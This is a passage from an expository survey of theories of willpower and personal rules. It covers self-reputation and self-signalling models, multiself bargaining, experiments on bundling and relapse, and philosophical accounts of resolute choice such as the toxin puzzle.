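A known last day therefore doesn't undo her restraint on Saturday, although it would in the punishment model. She is still unsure of herself on Sunday morning, so Saturday's record matters.

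Her initial confidence matters too. Suppose she starts with ρ = 0.2 and is certain to remember a lapse. If she held out on Saturday whether her will was strong or weak, holding out would leave ρ at 0.2, and she wouldn't try on Sunday. In equilibrium, she holds out half the time if her will is weak, so a success raises ρ to 1/3, and she then tries on Sunday with probability 0.6.

External control can prevent this learning. If a friend locks up the drink on Saturday, the woman stays sober but learns nothing, so ρ remains at 0.2 and she drinks from Sunday morning. If the friend had left her alone, she would have had a 36% chance of trying. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that strict parents may leave children dependent on control in the same way. But in their model, control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to the most confident.

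Restraint depends on remembering lapses, so a diary could help, but someone who has just given in doesn't want to write it down. Bénabou and Tirole show that she can record only her successes. If she always does so, and inventing one is enough trouble to deter her, she can later infer from a blank page that she gave in.

### When every choice becomes a test

The same fear of looking weak to oneself can make a rule too rigid. Suppose one day in five is exceptionally hard. On such a day the true strain of holding out is 48 and the reward is still only 45, so giving in would be sensible. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish four patterns of behaviour. In all of them, a strong-willed person holds out on ordinary days and a weak-willed person gives in on hard ones.

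| Rule | Strong will on a hard day | Weak will on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | gives in | gives in |
| Flexible | gives in | holds out |
| Bright line | holds out | holds out |
| Compulsive | holds out | gives in |

The flexible rule is often best, if the agent can sustain it. A bright line makes a strong-willed person too strict on hard days, but it restrains a weak-willed person on ordinary days. The compulsive rule also makes the strong-willed person too strict on hard days, but without restraining the weak-willed one on ordinary days.

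To see how someone could end up with the compulsive rule, suppose a weak will is weaker than before, so that even an ordinary craving feels like 60 and a weak-willed woman always gives in. A hard day's craving also feels like 60 to a strong-willed woman. Allowing for hard days, trying on Sunday is worth 57 to her on average, and she will try if ρ is at least 0.42. She starts the weekend with ρ = 0.6, and Saturday is a hard day.

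If she will accept the hard day as an excuse, she can give in on Saturday and still try on Sunday. If she will treat any lapse as proof of weakness, giving in would save her 15 on Saturday but leave her with 17 less on Sunday (40 instead of 57), so she holds out. She then ends up with 42 on Saturday instead of 45 and gains nothing on Sunday, because she would have tried anyway if she had forgiven herself. Both attitudes are equilibria, so she could be stuck with the harsher one.

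This assumes that on Sunday she can tell whether Saturday was hard. If she can't, the forgiving rule is no longer an equilibrium. A strong-willed woman who forgave herself would give in on one day in five and a weak-willed one every day, so a lapse would lower ρ from 0.6 to 0.23, and she wouldn't try on Sunday. She would try again after a lapse only if ρ started at 0.78 or higher. At 0.6, the compulsive rule is the only equilibrium left, and she would be better off forgetting her lapses.

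Excuses that nobody can check make some people laxer and others stricter. A weak-willed person who might have resisted can blame circumstances instead, and the more she trusts herself, the more readily she believes the excuse. A strong-willed person can't rely on being believed, so she resists even when she has a genuine excuse. Bénabou and Tirole present this as a new prediction that experiments could test.

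In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie also claims that his bargaining theory gives a rationale for compulsive disorders. Like Bénabou and Tirole, he blames the fear that one exception would lead to collapse, but he also blames rules that favour what is easy to count. Someone quite sure of her willpower could still have such a rule, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone certain of her willpower would give in on a hard day without worrying. Their theory therefore predicts that compulsion eases as self-confidence grows, while Ainslie's gives less reason to expect this.

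Some people seem to want protection from their own strictness. In a study by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, people chose in advance which prize they would take if they won a lottery, which was sometimes fictitious. About 25% preferred a luxury such as a massage to cash of equal or greater value, but only 8% preferred credit for groceries to cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would otherwise have spent the money on things like rent. This strictness is much milder than that of the workaholics and anorexics whom Bénabou and Tirole also hope to explain. They acknowledged in 2004 that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation makes people keep their rules.

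### Caring about what an act reveals

A drinker in Bénabou and Tirole's model wants to think well of herself only because it will affect what she does on Sunday. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec had earlier proposed a model of self-signalling in which people care about their self-image for its own sake. They divide the value of an act into outcome utility, which comes from what the act causes, and diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or pain of learning what it reveals about oneself. *A Response to Prelec* discusses his examples of an ex-smoker who considers having just one cigarette and a Calvinist tempted by a single enjoyable sin. Both acts have positive outcome utility and negative diagnostic utility.

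Suppose the cigarette would give the ex-smoker 3 units of pleasure, and being someone who has truly given up is worth 10 units to her. If smoking would lower her estimate of the probability that she has truly given up from 0.9 to 0.4, its diagnostic utility is −5. This loss is larger than the pleasure, so she refuses. By the same reasoning, hunger can please a dieter because it is a sign that she is keeping to her diet.

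Self-reputation and self-signalling make different predictions when there is no later conduct to influence. Bénabou and Tirole's weak-willed drinker always gives in on Sunday afternoon, but a self-signaller might hold out. In Monterosso's problem, once the angel has settled the smoker's future choices, self-reputation gives her no reason to refuse today's cigarette. A self-signaller could still refuse if smoking it would show her something unwelcome about herself that she hadn't learned from the angel.

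### Selves that literally bargain

In all these models, successive selves influence one another without negotiating. In *Multiself Bargaining*, Henkel (2021) instead gives the agent two selves that exist at the same time and bargain over what the agent will do. The two selves enjoy the same things equally and differ only in how they discount the future.

If the two selves fail to agree, they fight a Tullock contest, a standard model of conflict in which each side's chance of winning rises with its effort relative to the other's. The winner chooses the action it likes best. Both selves may do better by compromising, and Henkel assumes that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. For example, suppose the contest would be worth 40 to the patient self and 50 to the impatient one. A compromise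 worth 55 and 58 gives them gains of 15 and 8, with a product of 120. They would choose it over a compromise worth 60 and 55, which gives them gains of 20 and 5, with a product of 100.

Henkel shows that such an agent can reverse its preferences as rewards approach, though smoothly rather than all at once as a β-δ agent does. Adding or removing an option the agent doesn't choose can also change its choice. The same features of the two selves cause both effects, so people who show one should tend to show the other.

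Because the selves in Henkel's model coexist, each can make concessions to the other, which Ainslie's successive selves can't do. But Henkel's selves bargain over a single action, and the model doesn't depend on that action setting a precedent, so it explains compromise better than it explains personal rules.

Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, replace bargaining with a third party. This "Ego" divides a budget between a "Hot" self and a "Cold" self, and cares only about their welfare. Each self spends its own share. Under standard assumptions about preferences, neither gets the combination of goods it would most like, and each buys a more extreme mixture than it would if it controlled the whole budget.

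### What each model predicts after a lapse

Suppose that someone has given in, and that her tastes and circumstances are otherwise the same as before.

| Model | What she does next | If she forgets the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | indulges for good | keeps the rule |
| Bernheim and colleagues' harshest punishment | overspends once, then returns to saving | keeps the rule |
| Bénabou and Tirole | stops trying, unless an excuse saves her confidence | tries again |
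| Bodner and Prelec | resists less if there is little good opinion left to protect | protects it as before |
| Henkel | strikes the same bargain as before | no difference |

In the punishment models, an agent whose rule holds never lapses. The punishment is only what the agent would do after a lapse, so a real relapse must come from a mistake or shock that the model leaves out. Bénabou and Tirole's model does include lapses, since a weak-willed woman with little confidence gives in half the time.

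Recovery also works differently. An agent in the permanent punishment could return to its rule as soon as it decided to, which is why the punishment is hard to believe. Bénabou and Tirole's drinker, however, can regain confidence in her will only through new evidence that it is strong, and she gets none on days when she starts drinking in the morning.

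## What experiments show about bundling, lapses and willpower

Ainslie's explanation of willpower combines several claims that researchers can test one at a time. If he is right, people should wait more often when one choice settles a whole series than when they make each choice separately. They should also wait more often when they are free to change course later but believe that today's choice predicts what they will do. After a lapse, they should lose confidence in their future restraint, which should make them more likely to lapse again.

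The experiments get harder to interpret the closer they come to testing self-prediction. An experimenter can fix the rewards in a series, but a person's forecasts of her own behaviour may change while she decides. Wang and Monterosso (2025) explain in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* that this is why researchers have mostly studied parts of the process.

### When one choice settles the series

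The simplest experiments on bundling let one choice decide a whole series. Ainslie and Monterosso did this with rats in 2003, and others have done it with people. In one experiment that Wang and Monterosso describe, people chose between a smaller, sooner food reward and a larger, later one, and faced the same choice each week for five weeks. In the first week, they preferred the larger reward more strongly if that week's choice also settled the other four.

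An exponential discounter would choose the same way in both conditions, so the result suggests that these people discounted more steeply at short delays. Reward size could also explain the result, because psychologists often report that people are more patient about large rewards than small ones, and five rewards together are larger than one.

In either case, tying the choices together is a precommitment device. The first week's choice removes the later options, so the subject doesn't have to trust her later selves. The experimenter has set p (the chance that she will wait later if she waits today) to 1 and q (the same chance if she yields today) to 0.

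### When the link is only a suggestion

In 2001, Kirby and Guastello compared three groups of people making a series of choices. The first group had to choose the same way every time. The second expected the experimenters to contact them on each later date, when they could choose afresh. The third had the same freedom, but the experimenters also told them that their present choice was the best guide to how they would choose every time.

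Andre Hofmeyr and others gave smokers a milder hint in 2010. The researchers said that people often keep choosing as they did in the first week, but stressed that the smokers could choose again every two weeks. The smokers became significantly more patient.

Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, summarizes the two studies as showing that the suggestion made people choose the larger reward more often, but not as often as a binding link did. His theory predicts this order because a suggestion might widen the gap between p and q, while a binding link makes it as wide as possible.

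These two experiments come closer to testing self-prediction than the ones with binding links, but both have flaws. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) points out that Kirby and Guastello told participants the idea they were testing, so some people may have chosen patiently because they guessed what the experimenters expected. Kirby and Guastello also never asked anyone to make the later choices. The paper also criticizes the smokers' study, in which each offer depended on earlier answers, so a smoker might have got better offers by pretending to be impatient. Ainslie and Don Ross had worked on that study, so they were criticizing their own method.

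Another difficulty is that many small changes in presentation make people more patient. Wang and Monterosso report that people discount less when a question gives the date of a payment instead of the number of days until then. They also discount less after reminders of unrelated upcoming events, such as a haircut, and after thinking about why they do things instead of how. A hint that today's choice will recur might work the same way, by turning people's attention to the future or to their general aims, without changing what they expect of themselves.

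An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling another group that people often choose differently from week to week. That message also draws attention to later weeks, but it gives people no reason to treat today's choice as a precedent. If this group became just as patient, self-prediction would not be needed to explain the smokers' behaviour.

### An experiment without the hint

Ainslie and colleagues tested whether people bundle choices unprompted. They offered 230 students at Georgia State University a choice between real money, in sums from $10 to $300, and a larger sum 28 days later. Each student filled in 70 rows, and a dice roll determined which row would be paid. If the sum in that row was $100 or more, the student had only a one in ten chance of receiving it.

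| Group | Choices on each row | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | today or day 28 | 35 |
| Single choice, one day later | day 1 or day 29 | 29 |
| Single choice, 35 days later | day 35 or day 63 | 35 |
| Two free choices | today or day 28; day 35 or day 63 | 37 |
| Two forced choices | the same two, with one answer for both | 33 |
| Three free choices | the same two, and day 70 or day 98 | 31 |
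| Three forced choices | the same three, with one answer for all | 30 |

The researchers estimated what share of the choices fitted exponential discounting better than hyperbolic discounting. The share was 29.5% among students who made single choices and 73.7% among those who faced a series. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that people bundle when they can, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 7 to 82 percentage points. The 73.7% is the share for single choices plus the estimated effect of facing a series. Adding the estimated effect of forcing as well gives 120%, and a share can't exceed 100%, so we can't take the exact shares literally.

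A more exponential pattern also isn't necessarily more patient, since an exponential discounter can be very impatient. The series had no significant effect on the estimated discount rates. Better evidence of patience comes from Schuhr's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, which examines how often students chose the larger sum. Facing a series raised this share by about 4 percentage points for the smallest sums and 12 for the largest. For choices that offered money the same day, where temptation should be strongest, the increase was 5 to 17 points. These figures combine the free and forced groups, so they don't show how much more patient students became when they were free to choose differently.

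Even the free groups' results are weak evidence about self-prediction, because each student made every choice in one sitting. She could take the smaller sum today, choose the larger sum for the later dates, and know that nothing she did afterwards would change the later payments. She was like the smoker whose future conduct an angel has already settled. Under Ainslie's theory, she has no reason to wait today unless she sees the choice as a test of how she behaves outside the laboratory. She may also have picked the same option across a row just to be consistent, and that alone would make her look more like an exponential discounter.

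Adding up the rewards should have had little effect here either, because the hyperbolic curve that best fits the single choices (k = 1.16 per year) is shallow over these delays. On that curve, a typical student facing one choice will wait 28 days if the later reward is worth at least 8.9% more to her when it arrives. That threshold falls to 8.5% if she has to give one answer for two choices, and to 8.1% for three.

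Schuhr also counts another result in favour of bundling. An eighth group made single choices with all the sums tripled, and they chose much as the students with three choices did when money was available that day. But this could also mean that people are more patient when more money is at stake. The researchers also ran each arrangement in a single session, so any difference between the students in different sessions would look like an effect of the arrangement.

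### Is patience the same as self-control?

All these experiments treat choosing the larger, later reward as a sign of self-control. In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, van Baal, Walasek and colleagues argue that the standard task can't measure self-control. They think a person needs self-control when something tempts her away from what she thinks is best. Her choice between two sums of money doesn't show whether she is tempted in this way.

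They illustrate this with a variation on the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or wait for two. Suppose the immediate treat is an apple instead. A child who thinks she ought to eat the apple, but would much rather wait for the marshmallows, needs self-control to take the smaller reward. In another example, a woman who worries too much about money decides to enjoy dinner with a friend, but when the waiter comes, she can't stop herself from ordering the cheapest wine. She has saved money for later by giving in to the urge she had decided to resist.

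van Baal and colleagues also object to the common practice of using k as a measure of impulsiveness. Ainslie originally used the word for choices that reverse an earlier preference, which depend on the shape of the discount curve. In the hyperbolic formula, k determines both the shape and the steepness. A high k therefore can't tell us whether someone breaks her plans or consistently cares little about the future.

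Wang and Monterosso agree that the task leaves out much of real life but still think it is useful. People's scores stay fairly stable for at least a year. People with drug addictions tend to discount more steeply than others, and adolescents who discount steeply are more likely to become addicted to smoking later. These findings are good evidence that the task measures something related to addiction, but they don't address the suggestion by van Baal and colleagues that impatience and impulsivity may contribute to addiction separately.

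Their objection limits what the bundling experiments can show. A student choosing between two electronic payments may have no view about which she ought to take and may not feel tempted by either. If so, a series of choices could make her more patient without helping her resist temptation.

### What happens after a lapse

Ainslie compares successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2002, he, Monterosso and two colleagues modeled a lapse with a game between real players. When two players were cooperating steadily, the experimenters falsely reported a defection. A single false report made defection more common, and cooperation took many rounds to recover. When both players were defecting, a false report of cooperation had no significant effect beyond the next round.

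In this game, trust was easier to destroy than to build. A person's trust in her own resolutions might be similar, but the comparison is loose, because a player who believes that her partner has cheated may want to punish him or avoid being cheated again, and a later self can't punish an earlier one. We would need other evidence to show that resolutions fail for the same reason as cooperation between two players.

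Clinicians have observed a similar pattern in people trying to abstain, which psychologists call the abstinence violation effect, where a small lapse turns into a full relapse. The usual explanation is that the lapse makes people feel bad and lose confidence in themselves. Ainslie attributes the effect to the collapse of a person's bargain with their future selves, since someone who no longer expects to stay sober has less to lose by drinking more.

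An experiment that Ainslie cites counts against the idea that the first drink also stimulates the appetite chemically. Researchers gave alcoholic volunteers punch with or without alcohol, and both versions tasted the same. Believing they had drunk alcohol made the volunteers crave it, but the alcohol itself did not.

This is good evidence that beliefs can cause craving, but it doesn't show which belief matters. Some volunteers may have thought they had spoiled their sobriety, as Ainslie's theory suggests. Others may have craved more alcohol because they associated its taste with getting drunk. A volunteer who accepts a drink from an experimenter also has an unusually good excuse, so she may not count the drink as a lapse.

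If lapses do damage people's trust in themselves, treating every drink as a disaster gives an alcoholic more reason to refuse the first drink but less reason to refuse the second. Wang and Monterosso recognize this risk in twelve-step programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous, which teach that an alcoholic who starts drinking can't stop. They also report that these programmes promote abstinence well compared with other treatments. That success is weak evidence for bundling, because members also get support from one another.

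Ainslie thinks the programmes' advice to resolve to stay sober one day at a time helps people who have broken many resolutions. They may be unable to believe a promise to give up drink for ever but still believe a promise to stay sober today, and keeping it could begin to restore their trust in their own promises.

Fresh starts may also help. In one study, people chose healthier food after researchers encouraged them to see a period as a new beginning. On Ainslie's theory, this might work by putting later choices into a new category that contains no lapses. Wang and Monterosso suggest instead that a fresh start changes what people compare their options with. They usually compare them with what they already do, so giving up a habitual snack feels like a loss. Healthier choices fit both explanations, so the study doesn't distinguish between them.

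### Too little confidence and too much

In Monterosso's problem, a smoker who is certain that she will smoke in the future, or certain that she won't, has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. Wang and Monterosso see some support for this in research on drug addiction and gambling that links both underconfidence and overconfidence to later failures of self-control.

Both findings have simpler explanations that don't require anyone to treat today's choice as a precedent. A heavily addicted smoker may have little confidence because she correctly expects quitting to be hard. An overconfident gambler may fail because he sees no need to stay away from casinos.

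General confidence is also the wrong thing to measure. In the series of seven 60/100 choices, an agent waits only if p exceeds q by at least 0.54. The table compares two people who face this series.

| | Chance of waiting later if she waits today (p) | Chance of waiting later if she yields today (q) | Difference | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident person | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | yields |
| Doubtful person | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | waits |

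A questionnaire that asked only how confident these two people felt would give the higher score to the one who yields.

### Habits instead of willpower

People who seem to have a strong will may rarely need it. Wang and Monterosso report that people with the fewest self-control problems have more good habits in areas such as health and money, but are not especially good at overriding automatic responses. For example, someone who always runs after her morning coffee may put on her shoes without considering whether she feels like running.

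Neuroscientists call an action a habit if it continues when the animal no longer values the result. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the same food away from the lever, together with a drug that makes it sick. A rat with little training stops pressing the lever, but a rat with a lot of training keeps pressing it.

If bad habits were like this, raising the stakes of each choice would do little to break them. The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins believe this happens in addiction. They suggest that craving may be a rationalization that follows the behaviour instead of causing it.

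Wang and Monterosso disagree, because smokers respond to incentives. When a treatment programme pays smokers a small amount for each day of confirmed abstinence, more of them abstain throughout the treatment. They also compare a smoker with a driver who absent-mindedly sets off for her old office. The driver turns round as soon as she notices her mistake, but a smoker on her way to buy cigarettes continues even though she knows where she is going.

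The payments show that smoking depends partly on what smokers expect to gain or lose, as any theory of bargaining requires. Habit could also contribute. Wang and Monterosso think a familiar cue, such as an empty plate, may bring smoking to mind so quickly that the smoker never considers anything else.

A personal rule can also turn into a habit. Someone who resolves to drink only water with meals may have to remind herself at first, and later reach for the water without thinking. Her behaviour looks the same at both stages. Researchers could distinguish rules from habits by studying people with amnesia, who can form habits normally but have great difficulty remembering events. Wang and Monterosso expect intertemporal bargaining to depend on memory, because a person who forgets her broken promises has no reason to distrust the next one. If they are right, severe amnesia should weaken personal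 rules but leave habits intact.

### Effort and the brain

Another view is that willpower is the effort of suppressing an urge. This fits the idea that a patient system in the brain competes with an impatient one. The first imaging study of people choosing between sooner and later rewards seemed to find both systems, but later studies cast doubt on this. Kable and Glimcher found that the supposedly impatient regions were no more sensitive to immediate rewards than people's own choices would predict.

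Ainslie describes two studies by Luo and others that suggest willpower may not always take effort. In one, the researchers paired sooner and later rewards that people liked equally when choosing between them. When people could get only one of the rewards, without choosing, the later one produced less activity in the brain's reward centres than the sooner one. Having to choose seemed to make the later reward relatively more attractive.

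In the other study, areas at the side of the frontal cortex, which many researchers associate with self-control, were often more active when people chose the later reward, but mostly in people whose choices wavered. Ainslie suggests that these people were making an effort to compensate for unreliable preferences, while people with stable preferences used a less effortful process, possibly intertemporal bargaining.

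This is speculative, since a stable preference may just be a strong one, and Ainslie himself calls the evidence "far from definitive". Twelve years later, Wang and Monterosso still thought neuroscience had revealed little about intertemporal bargaining.

### Testing the forecast itself

In the experiments on bundling, researchers change the rewards or the instructions and then observe what people choose. The results don't show that a person's forecast of her own behaviour changed in between, or that this change made her wait. This evidence therefore leaves untested the part of Ainslie's theory that distinguishes it from explanations based on attention, consistency or habit.

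Researchers could ask people for the two forecasts directly. For example, they could ask a smoker how likely she is to refuse a cigarette tomorrow if she refuses one tonight, and how likely if she smokes tonight. If Ainslie is right, smokers whose two answers differ widely should resist more often than those whose answers are similar, even if both groups are equally addicted and equally confident overall. But the question encourages the smoker to see tonight's cigarette as a test case, so asking it could create the effect the researchers want to measure. They would need a comparison group that was asked only afterwards, or not at all.

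An experiment based on Bénabou and Tirole's theory would avoid this problem. In their model, a weak-willed person resists temptation today only if she is likely enough to remember a lapse tomorrow. Researchers could tell half of a group of dieters that they will see a record of today's meals before they choose tomorrow's, and the other half that they will see it only after the study ends. Both groups would know that someone was keeping a record, so embarrassment should affect them about equally. If the first group ate less on the first day, the most likely reason would be that they cared what their later selves would learn from the record.

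## Keeping a resolution without recalculating

In the models so far, a resolution helps an agent only by changing what the agent expects to gain or lose. For example, a dieter refuses dessert because eating it would damage her confidence in her diet. Several philosophers think that once she has decided to refuse dessert, her intention can also make refusing rational even if eating it now looks better.

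Standard decision theory does not allow for keeping a resolution without recalculating, as Bermúdez explains in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. The theory assumes that a rational agent considers only how it values its options when it chooses, not how it valued them before. Decision theorists call this assumption time separability. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected it and defended resolute choice, in which an agent carries out its plan even though another act now looks better.

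Suppose that in the 60/100 choice, the agent can bind itself five days ahead for a fee that reduces LL from 100 to 90.

| Outcome | Value five days ahead | Value when SS is due |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for LL without binding itself | 14.3 | 50 |
| Binds itself and gets LL less the fee | 12.9 | 45 |
| Takes SS | 10.0 | 60 |

A myopic agent makes no arrangements and takes the smaller, sooner reward (SS). A sophisticated agent foresees that it would do the same, so it pays a fee to bind itself to waiting. A resolute agent waits without being bound and saves the fee. The sophisticated agent's earlier and later selves would both prefer that outcome to the one it paid for.

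That is a reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't explain how a rational agent could choose 50 when 60 is available. Bermúdez notes that decision theorists have mostly debated whether resolute choice is rational and said little about how anyone manages it.

### A prize for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which having an intention is valuable but carrying it out is not. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight. If she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

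Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. Then intending to drink and drinking is worth $990,000 to her, and intending to drink but not drinking is worth $1 million. If she never forms the intention, she gets nothing.

Her first idea is to take the money and not drink the toxin. But if that is still her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink, so she won't be paid. She then thinks she will have to drink it after all, which the money would make well worth it. But by the afternoon she will know whether she has the money, and drinking can't affect that, so she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She considers forming the intention tonight and dropping it in the morning, but if she plans to change her mind, she doesn't yet intend to drink.

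The contract forbids her from arranging an extra reason to drink, such as agreeing to give everything she owns to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't drink. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, she can only tell herself firmly that she will drink.

Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. People's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe. The prize gives the woman a reason to form the intention, but no reason to drink.

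### Judging a way of deliberating by its results

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a rational person could win the prize, because it would be rational for her to drink. He starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first farmer wants help with his harvest, and his neighbour will help only if she believes that he will help her in return. But he is about to retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, he has nothing to gain by helping her. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he can't sincerely assure her that he will help, and he has to harvest alone. (Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who needs a lift from a driver he will later have no reason to pay, has the same problem.)

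Gauthier's solution is to judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and the opportunities it creates. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to keep his word can get help that an opportunist can't.

An agent doesn't have to keep every commitment. When the time comes to keep one, he compares how he would fare by keeping it with how he would have fared if he had never made it. If keeping it is at least as good, he keeps it. Otherwise he does whatever is now best. Suppose he offered $100 for something worth $100 to him, and then realizes that the owner would have taken $50. He should still pay, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. But if he rashly promised to meet a friend when he needs the time to prepare for an important interview,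 he may break the promise.

By this test, the woman should drink the toxin, since $990,000 is better than nothing. Gauthier adds that it would be rational for her to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube ready to pour the toxin into her mouth, if the billionaire would accept this as proof of her intention. Deciding to drink the toxin would achieve the same thing with less discomfort.

The example of the woman strapped to a couch doesn't show that drinking the toxin would be a rational choice for someone free to refuse, because she has no choice to make in the morning. A critic could say that it is rational to become a person who would drink, but still irrational to drink. Gauthier replies that rational people would then have to make themselves irrational to get what they want, and he prefers a theory that doesn't require this. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's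 Toxin Puzzle*, denies that drinking is rational just because intending to drink is.

The test also supports self-control less than we might expect. In the 60/100 choice, suppose the agent would have paid the binding fee if it hadn't made a resolution. When SS falls due, waiting is worth 50 to it, and paying to be bound would have been worth 45, so it should keep the resolution. But if it had no way to bind itself, then without the resolution it would have taken SS, worth 60. By the agent's values at that moment, the resolution was foolish, so it may take SS. Gauthier sets aside cases in which an agent's values change, and he concedes that no way of deliberating can always serve an agent's aim, because its perspective changes over time.

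The test does rule out some ways of threatening oneself. Gauthier's example is a farmer who threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour helps. If the threat fails, he shouldn't carry it out, because doing so would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. A dieter might vow to cancel her holiday if she eats a dessert. Once she has eaten it, cancelling the holiday would only make things worse. If she knows she reasons this way, the vow won't deter her.

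### Why planners leave their plans alone

Michael Bratman agrees that plans matter but thinks the woman shouldn't drink. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* explains that people need plans because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Suppose Bratman plans to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon and fly home that evening. He still has to decide how to get to the airport, but he can rule out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits, because it clashes with meeting his friend. If he kept reconsidering his plans, they could not simplify his decisions this way.

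Intentions therefore need some stability. Suppose a woman arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might prefer a nearby concert if she reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and could upset her other arrangements. If switching would gain her 5 units of enjoyment and reconsidering would lose her 8, she does better to go in.

People can't calculate every time whether a plan is worth reconsidering, because that calculation takes time too. They mostly rely on habits that determine when they reconsider, and Bratman thinks it is reasonable to follow a habit that serves one's ends well enough in the long run. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering it.

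McClennen argued that this theory should lead Bratman to endorse drinking the toxin. The woman's evening self wants her to drink and her afternoon self doesn't, so the two have a coordination problem. A habit of sticking to such plans would solve it and earn her a million dollars.

Bratman replies with an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had raised against some utilitarians, who justified moral rules by their good consequences but followed a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Smart called this "rule-worship". Bratman thinks drinking the toxin out of habit would be a similar mistake, since by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking it will only make the drinker ill. Someone who can see that she would do better to drop a plan, even allowing for the effort of reconsidering, should think again unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement.

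Bratman and Kavka therefore both reject drinking the toxin. Bratman also holds that yesterday's intention can make an act reasonable today if reasonable habits keep the agent from reconsidering, a claim Kavka's argument doesn't rely on. Gauthier and McClennen think an earlier intention can make an act reasonable even when the agent has reconsidered and can see that another act would be better for her from now on.

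### The second glass of wine

Most temptations differ from the toxin case in that giving in leaves the person worse off later. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman discusses a person who enjoys wine at dinner but wants to work afterwards. She prefers a pattern of one glass every evening to a pattern of two, so she adopts a one-glass policy. During dinner, however, she often prefers a second glass just this once. A habit of not reconsidering can't help her if she stops to think about the choice.

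Bratman gives two reasons why she might still rationally refuse. One is that her policy has a stronger claim to represent where she stands than her preference for a second glass does. The preference concerns only this evening, while the policy organizes her thoughts and actions over many evenings, and he thinks such connections help to make her the same person over time.

The other reason is anticipated regret. Bratman accepts that a present preference normally overrides an old policy, because otherwise people would be following policies for their own sake. But this person knows that she will regret a second glass and will be glad if she refuses it. Planners normally care how they will see things later, so this knowledge can stop her present preference from overriding her policy.

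Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a two-part condition for keeping to a plan, which is that when the plan is over, the agent would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. The toxin case, in which someone is paid for intending to drink a toxin whether or not she later drinks it, fails this condition because someone who has the money and didn't drink has nothing to regret.

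We can compare this condition with Gauthier's test. The table assumes that the agent judges by its values when it has to act and would later regret taking SS.

| Choice | Gauthier's test | Bratman's regret condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after receiving the money | drink | don't drink |
| 60/100, if it would otherwise have paid to bind itself | wait | wait |
| 60/100, with no way to bind itself | take SS | wait |

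Bratman's account therefore fits ordinary temptation better. Its weakness is that the result depends on when the agent looks back. A student who misses a party to revise may be glad the next morning and sorry ten years later. The end of the plan is a natural time to choose, but her opinion then isn't necessarily more accurate than her later one. A miser who will always be glad that he saved also counts as rational on this account. Bratman accepts this limit because he is asking only whether people act rationally given their own values and policies, not whether those values are good.

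### Refusing to reopen the question

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), pays more attention to how people resist temptation, which he thinks often changes a person's judgement as well as her desires. A smoker who is trying to quit may come to believe that one more cigarette would be fine, and then her judgement can't help her refuse it.

According to Holton, a resolution combines two intentions. A smoker who resolves to quit intends not to smoke, and she also intends not to let anything deflect her from that intention. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of someone who decides to make pizza instead of pasta. She has an ordinary intention rather than a resolution, because she isn't trying to protect her decision from temptation.

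When the craving comes, Holton's smoker sticks to her resolution not to smoke without reconsidering whether her health matters more than the cigarette. Holton considers this rational because it is reasonable to have a tendency not to reconsider resolutions under temptation.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that a craving can weaken the smoker's second intention, to leave the question closed, just as easily as her first intention, not to smoke. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that even separate reasons for the second intention won't be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. The second intention can fail, then, but it could still help if the smoker has practised turning her attention elsewhere before she starts to weigh whether to smoke.

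Another objection, raised in *Guard against temptation*, is that accounts based on not reconsidering can't help once she starts weighing whether to smoke. She now judges that she should smoke, and it is hard to see what could motivate her not to. Hinchman (2017) asks why her view when she acts shouldn't determine what is rational for her. He answers that forming an intention involves expecting to be "swept along" later by the story in which she understands herself.

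*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that a smoker who has changed her mind about quitting should treat the change as a disagreement with her earlier self. If a friend with equally good judgement disagreed with her, she might become less sure of her opinion. Similarly, last week, when she had no craving, she judged that she should never smoke again, and this gives her a reason to doubt her present opinion even after thinking again. The reason applies only if her judgement has changed, because someone who still thinks he shouldn't smoke but wants to already agrees with his earlier self.

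### What the person over time should do

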